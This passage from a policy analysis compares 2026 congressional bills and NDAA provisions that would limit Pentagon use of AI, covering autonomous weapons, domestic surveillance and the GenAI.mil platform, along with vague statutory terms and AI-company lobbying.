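Several of these disputes would matter less if a statute set the limits, since it would apply to every supplier and the Pentagon couldn't repeal it. That is Rozenshtein's main conclusion, and commentators with quite different politics share it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it needs new legal restrictions rather than trust in a company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also says Congress should decide, and quotes Judge Lin, who wrote in the Anthropic case that such disputes were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation".

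Pentagon contracts currently set limits where other rules don't. The department buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, so its contract terms can become "de facto rules" well beyond the military, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026).

Senators introduced at least six relevant bills in 2026, and Just Security compares them in detail. The last column gives the likely effect on GenAI.mil, which none of the bill summaries discusses.

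| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions | Likely effect on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans AI from launching nuclear weapons, mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human authorisation | Could stop staff from profiling Americans in bulk |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Restricts domestic surveillance, nuclear uses and most fully autonomous weapons; sends uncertain outputs to a person for review | Could restrict profiling and require more checking |
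| HALO Act | Schiff | Gives a human commander the final say; requires records; protects whistleblowers; bans some uses in mass surveillance | Could help staff who report misuse |
| RAIDA Act | Coons, Reed | Sets testing and certification rules for autonomous weapons | Very little |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Requires weapon design and training that preserve human judgment | Very little |
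| WARP Act | Kelly, Cotton | Makes the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills of military personnel | Could cover officers who draft plans with chatbots |

These proposals have the best chance of passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added the WARP Act and text based largely on the RAIDA Act to its version, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous systems, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets. The committee also wanted a database of failures and near misses. It adopted less specific protection against domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators had proposed.

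The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and create a programme for reporting AI incidents, which appears in a section list from the House Armed Services Committee. It may go further than the Senate's in one respect. Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that it would require "some kind of governance" of both the weapons and the AI tools that help plan strikes. If so, it might cover an operations order that officers write with a chatbot.

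None of this seems to have become law by early December. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the Iran war (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also tied their bill to a disputed voter ID measure. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. On 16 November, *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* (Brest, 2026) reported that Republicans had only a couple of weeks left to pass their agenda before a Democratic majority took over.

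Bills that don't pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats wrote most of the surveillance limits, so those limits might do better in the new Congress, but Trump could veto them.

Even if the Senate text passes, it would settle much more about autonomous weapons than about GenAI.mil. The committee largely left out the bans on domestic surveillance, which are the provisions that matter most for an unclassified office platform. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill from October that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Reports to Congress might reveal when a supplier loosens its safeguards, if the rules require that information, but voluntary guidance would not prevent a supplier from loosening them.

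A statute can be as vague as a contract. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes her bill as a ban on autonomous weapons that kill "without human authorization". But according to Responsible Statecraft, the bill bans weapons that kill without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that critics of Directive 3000.09 already find too loose. Just Security finds no full definition of meaningful human control in any of the bills. Likewise, if Congress bans "mass" surveillance without saying how many people count as "mass", the Pentagon's lawyers will be the first to decide whether a list of phone owners is long enough to qualify.

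The companies would also be involved in the legislative process. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examined nine AI companies with Pentagon business. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees increased their donations to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60%. The companies' spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, though the largest arms makers still spend far more. A law could still reflect suppliers' interests, but people outside the Pentagon could read it, unlike the GenAI.mil contract.

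Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write all or part of the autonomous weapons directive into law, keep a power to waive it, and have strict provisions expire after a year or two. Congress could set rules for personal data on GenAI.mil the same way. An expiry date would force lawmakers to reassess what the models can do, but the protections would lapse if they failed to agree on a replacement.
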